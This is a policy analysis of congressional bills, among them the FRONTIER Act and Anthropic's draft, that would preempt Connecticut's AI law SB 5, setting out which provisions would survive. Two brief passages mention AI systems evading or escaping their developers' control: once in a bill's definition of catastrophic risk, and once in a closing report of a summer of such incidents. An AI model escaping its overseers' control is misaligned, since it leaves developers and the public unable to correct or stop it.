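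## Bills in Congress that would override state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws, which a president can't do by executive order. Since 2025, some members have tried to stop states from regulating AI, but none of their proposals has become law. The main AI safety bill now in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the earlier attempts and would leave almost all of SB 5 in force.

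### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included software that uses statistics to produce a score that materially influences a decision, so the term would have covered ShelfRank even if nobody considered it AI.

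The House text exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. It had no exemption for child safety. If Connecticut had already passed SB 5, the state would have had to wait until 2035 to enforce most of it.

Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a five-year version that exempted child safety laws that didn't put an undue burden on AI. A company whose chatbot flirted with a 14-year-old could still have argued that the state's law was unduly burdensome. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once it was clear the moratorium would fail.

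Republican leaders tried that autumn to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. They gave up in December, and Trump signed his executive order soon afterwards. The children's online safety bills that Bob Duff warned Congress about in March 2026 are a particular risk for SB 5. Even if an AI bill exempts state child safety laws, a separate law on children's safety could replace Connecticut's rules on chatbots and feeds with weaker ones.

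### What the White House asked for

In March 2026 the White House published a short legislative framework, not a bill, recommending that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate how companies develop AI, burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it, or punish developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their zoning powers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their general laws, including those against fraud and those that protect consumers and children.

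The recommendation about legal activities is the one that threatens SB 5's hiring notices. Employers can legally rank applicants by hand without telling them, so they could argue that requiring a notice when software does the ranking unduly burdens a legal activity. Connecticut would answer that adding a paragraph to an application form is not an undue burden. The framework doesn't define an undue burden, so the outcome would depend on how Congress wrote the recommendation into law.

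SB 5's chatbot rules for minors are also more vulnerable to being overridden than they look. The December order directed the president's advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, but the framework's exemption for laws protecting children covers laws of general application. A ban on child sexual abuse material qualifies because it applies whether a person or a model made the image, while a rule that stops companion chatbots from simulating loneliness applies only to AI. A bill that used the framework's wording might therefore override the chatbot rule, even though a bill that followed the order would spare it.

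Some members of Congress also want a broad rule. H.R. 5388, a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, calls for a "permissive national framework" for both AI models and AI systems while the federal government develops its own guardrails. Under one of its principles, preemption should be time limited and use precise definitions to avoid unnecessary litigation. The phrase "undue burdens" would not be precise enough, since a company could sue over almost any state rule to find out whether its burden was undue.

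### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft had four other sponsors, two from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reporter, Mollenkamp, notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the plan to override state laws.

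It is unclear what "targeting the development of AI models" would have covered. SB 5's metadata rule makes companies build their image generators in a particular way, so a company could have argued that it targets development. Connecticut could have replied that the rule applies to the files a finished product creates.

In July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte describes as developed within the larger framework. It replaces the vague phrase with a list of subjects. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning:

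- the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, such as a developer's safety policies or test results
- audits and other outside checks of how a developer handles those risks
- reports to government bodies about safety incidents

The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as SB 5, but it also includes a model that evades its developer's control, as California's SB 53 does.

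Section 9 then lists what states may still do. They may:

- apply general laws that don't target AI developers
- regulate companies and people that use AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, if they put no substantive duties on developers about developing, training, evaluating or releasing models
- protect minors from harm caused by AI, including through rules on sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls
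- set rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI

SB 5's hiring notices hardly need these exemptions. Section 9 counts anyone who builds a model of any size as an AI developer, including ShelfRank's maker, and SB 5 requires that company to give employers information about its product. But section 9 doesn't cover that information, because it concerns how the software assesses job applicants and has nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

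The whistleblower section of SB 5 comes closer to being overridden because it deals with catastrophic risks. Most of it concerns how a developer treats its own staff, which isn't on the list of subjects. But SB 5 also makes large developers update an employee who has reported a danger, and the update may describe how the company is managing the risk. A developer could argue that the bill covers these updates because it applies to disclosures to a state, the public "or other person". A court would probably find this far-fetched. Even if the court agreed, the developer would escape only the duty to send updates. It would still need an anonymous channel and couldn't have a policy that allows retaliation.

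The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says section 9 is aimed at state laws on frontier safety, and gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. Connecticut left SB 53's publication and reporting duties out of SB 5, so section 9 would override much less in Connecticut than in those states.

The bill doesn't define "new", so a court would have to decide what it means. If it means duties that a state adopts after the federal law, SB 53 would survive because California passed it in 2025, which can't be what the sponsors intend. If it means duties that go beyond the federal ones, a state could perhaps copy the federal rules and enforce its own version.

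### What the bill would give Connecticut in return

The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules it overrides with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The biggest developers would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the department, with a report at least every six months.

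State attorneys general could choose to receive many of these reports, and could sue developers that broke the rules. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, compared with $1,000 per violation for a frontier developer under SB 5. On the largest AI models, Connecticut's Attorney General would have considerably more power under the federal bill than under SB 5, and he would keep SB 5's whistleblower rules. But he couldn't always use that power. Under the section on outside assessment, for example, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put his lawsuit on hold.

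The FRONTIER Act would also cover some companies that SB 5 doesn't count as large frontier developers. For example, a developer that takes in $200 million a year but spends $2 billion a year building models falls below SB 5's $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover it, because its test includes AI spending as well as revenue, and its revenue threshold is only $50 million over three years.

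Section 9 would mainly limit what Connecticut could add later. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but section 9's override has no end date. If the legislature decided in 2029 that the federal safety frameworks were inadequate, it couldn't require better ones.

The limit on incident reports may also reach further than the sponsors intend. The heading refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and doesn't require the incident to be catastrophic. If Connecticut required chatbot operators to report crisis referrals, as California will, a company that builds and runs its own chatbot could object that the state was making a developer report safety incidents. The exemption for minors would protect the rule as it applies to children, but probably not as it applies to adults.

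### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone. The FRONTIER Act covers much the same subjects.

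Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. SB 5 doesn't give anyone the power to suspend a model on that ground. It does let the Attorney General seek an injunction against a frontier developer for breaking the whistleblower rules, but that is a different ground, so the ban should not block an order to set up a reporting channel.

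Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the draft lets states keep their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability, and that it favours the states where its wording is ambiguous. He argued that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a "very strong federal standard", and that any override should be narrow.

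Critics mostly accept that principle but don't think the draft meets it. Mowshowitz denies that the standard is very strong. Hashim objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so once state laws were overridden, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. That objection is serious because AI changes so quickly. The FRONTIER Act handles it better, since the department would have to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year.

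The difference over evaluators could affect SB 5's verification pilot. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers nationally, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Requiring state approval would be stricter than the draft's rule, so the draft might override Connecticut's programme. Cimino called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. That change would probably protect the pilot.

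### Which parts of SB 5 would survive

The table applies each proposal to SB 5 as enacted. The entries for the White House framework are the least certain because it isn't written as law.

| Part of SB 5 | House moratorium, 2025 | White House framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring notices | Blocked | At risk | Survive | Probably survive |
| Use of a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | Probably survives | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
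| Chatbot rules for minors | Blocked | Unclear | Survive | Survive |
| Chatbot crisis protocol for all ages | Blocked | At risk | Survives | Probably survives |
| Whistleblowers at frontier developers | Unclear | At risk | Survives, except perhaps the updates | Survives |
| Metadata in AI-generated media | Blocked | At risk | Survives | Probably survives |
| Verification pilot | Unclear | Unclear | Probably survives | Unclear until the rewrite |
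| AI in state agencies | Unclear | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |

A clause limited to frontier safety, like those in the last two columns, would leave nearly every provision in force. The main exception is the pilot, because such a clause covers outside verification. The pilot should still survive the FRONTIER Act, because participation is voluntary and the bill would only stop states from imposing obligations on developers. But it would block Connecticut from later making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks.

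Under a broad clause on AI systems, SB 5 would depend on the exemptions, and they don't fit it equally well.

An exemption for child safety would cover the bans on chatbot romance and manipulation, which protect only minors, but not all of the crisis protocol, which protects everyone. If a 35-year-old told a companion chatbot that he wanted to kill himself, the operator could argue that federal law overrode Connecticut's requirement to refer him to the 988 line. Connecticut couldn't make operators keep the protocol for adults, though most would probably use one protocol for all users because including adults costs little.

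An exemption for general laws would preserve the ban on job discrimination, which applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. The exemption would probably also cover SB 5's discrimination clause, because that clause only stops employers from using software as an excuse for discrimination. Even if Congress overrode the clause, employers would gain little because the general ban would still apply.

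The hiring notices are harder to save this way because they single out automated tools. An employer owes no notice when a recruiter does the ranking herself. Connecticut could still point out that SB 5 also covers tools that aren't AI, and that it enforces the notices through its general statute on unfair trade practices. If Congress overrode the notices, the rejected applicant in New Haven would keep her right to complain of discrimination but lose the notice that might have led her to use it.

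The metadata rule fits none of the usual exemptions because it applies to private companies, protects adults as well as children, and concerns only AI. A broad preemption clause would probably override California's similar law too, and companies could then choose whether to keep marking their images.

An exemption for a state's own purchases would protect more than the rules for state agencies. Connecticut buys a lot of software, and it could refuse to buy a hiring tool unless the developer had tested it for bias. The developer would then have little reason to sell an untested version to other buyers. This would indirectly achieve some of what the unions wanted from SB 435, even if Congress barred the state from regulating private employers' software.

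### After the midterms

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's last action as its referral to two House committees on July 23. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They would be introducing it in a new Congress, after Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well.

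A broad moratorium looks unlikely to pass soon. It failed when Republicans controlled both chambers, and they are about to lose both. Supporters could still try to attach one to a must-pass bill, as they did in 2025, and the last weeks of this Congress are their best remaining chance.

A narrow override is more plausible, and the election may even have improved its chances. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal safety law will probably need some Republican support, and Trump can veto it. Cimino points out that some members are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also constrain regulation. Democrats who want federal safety rules may have to make a concession to them, and the obvious one is to override a few state laws on frontier models. Three Democrats have already sponsored a bill that would do so.

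Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act predates a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and he argues that Congress should now pass something stronger. If it does, companies facing heavier federal duties may ask for wider protection from state laws in return. Congress could easily agree to override the hiring notices and the metadata rule, because they have fewer defenders there than child safety does.

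NetChoice's advice to wait for a federal framework has turned out to be poor for employers, because the FRONTIER Act would not relieve them of the notice duties that begin in October 2027. Chatbot companies have even less reason to wait, since their duties begin on January 1, before the new Congress meets.

Connecticut's legislators also return in January and can start on work arising from SB 5, including the study on AI-related layoffs and the working group's proposal on synthetic content. Neither subject is on the FRONTIER Act's list, and neither is bias testing of hiring software, so the bill would leave Connecticut free to require that testing from employers or from companies like ShelfRank's developer. The June draft might have blocked the state from requiring it of developers if a court decided that a duty to test a model targets the model's development.
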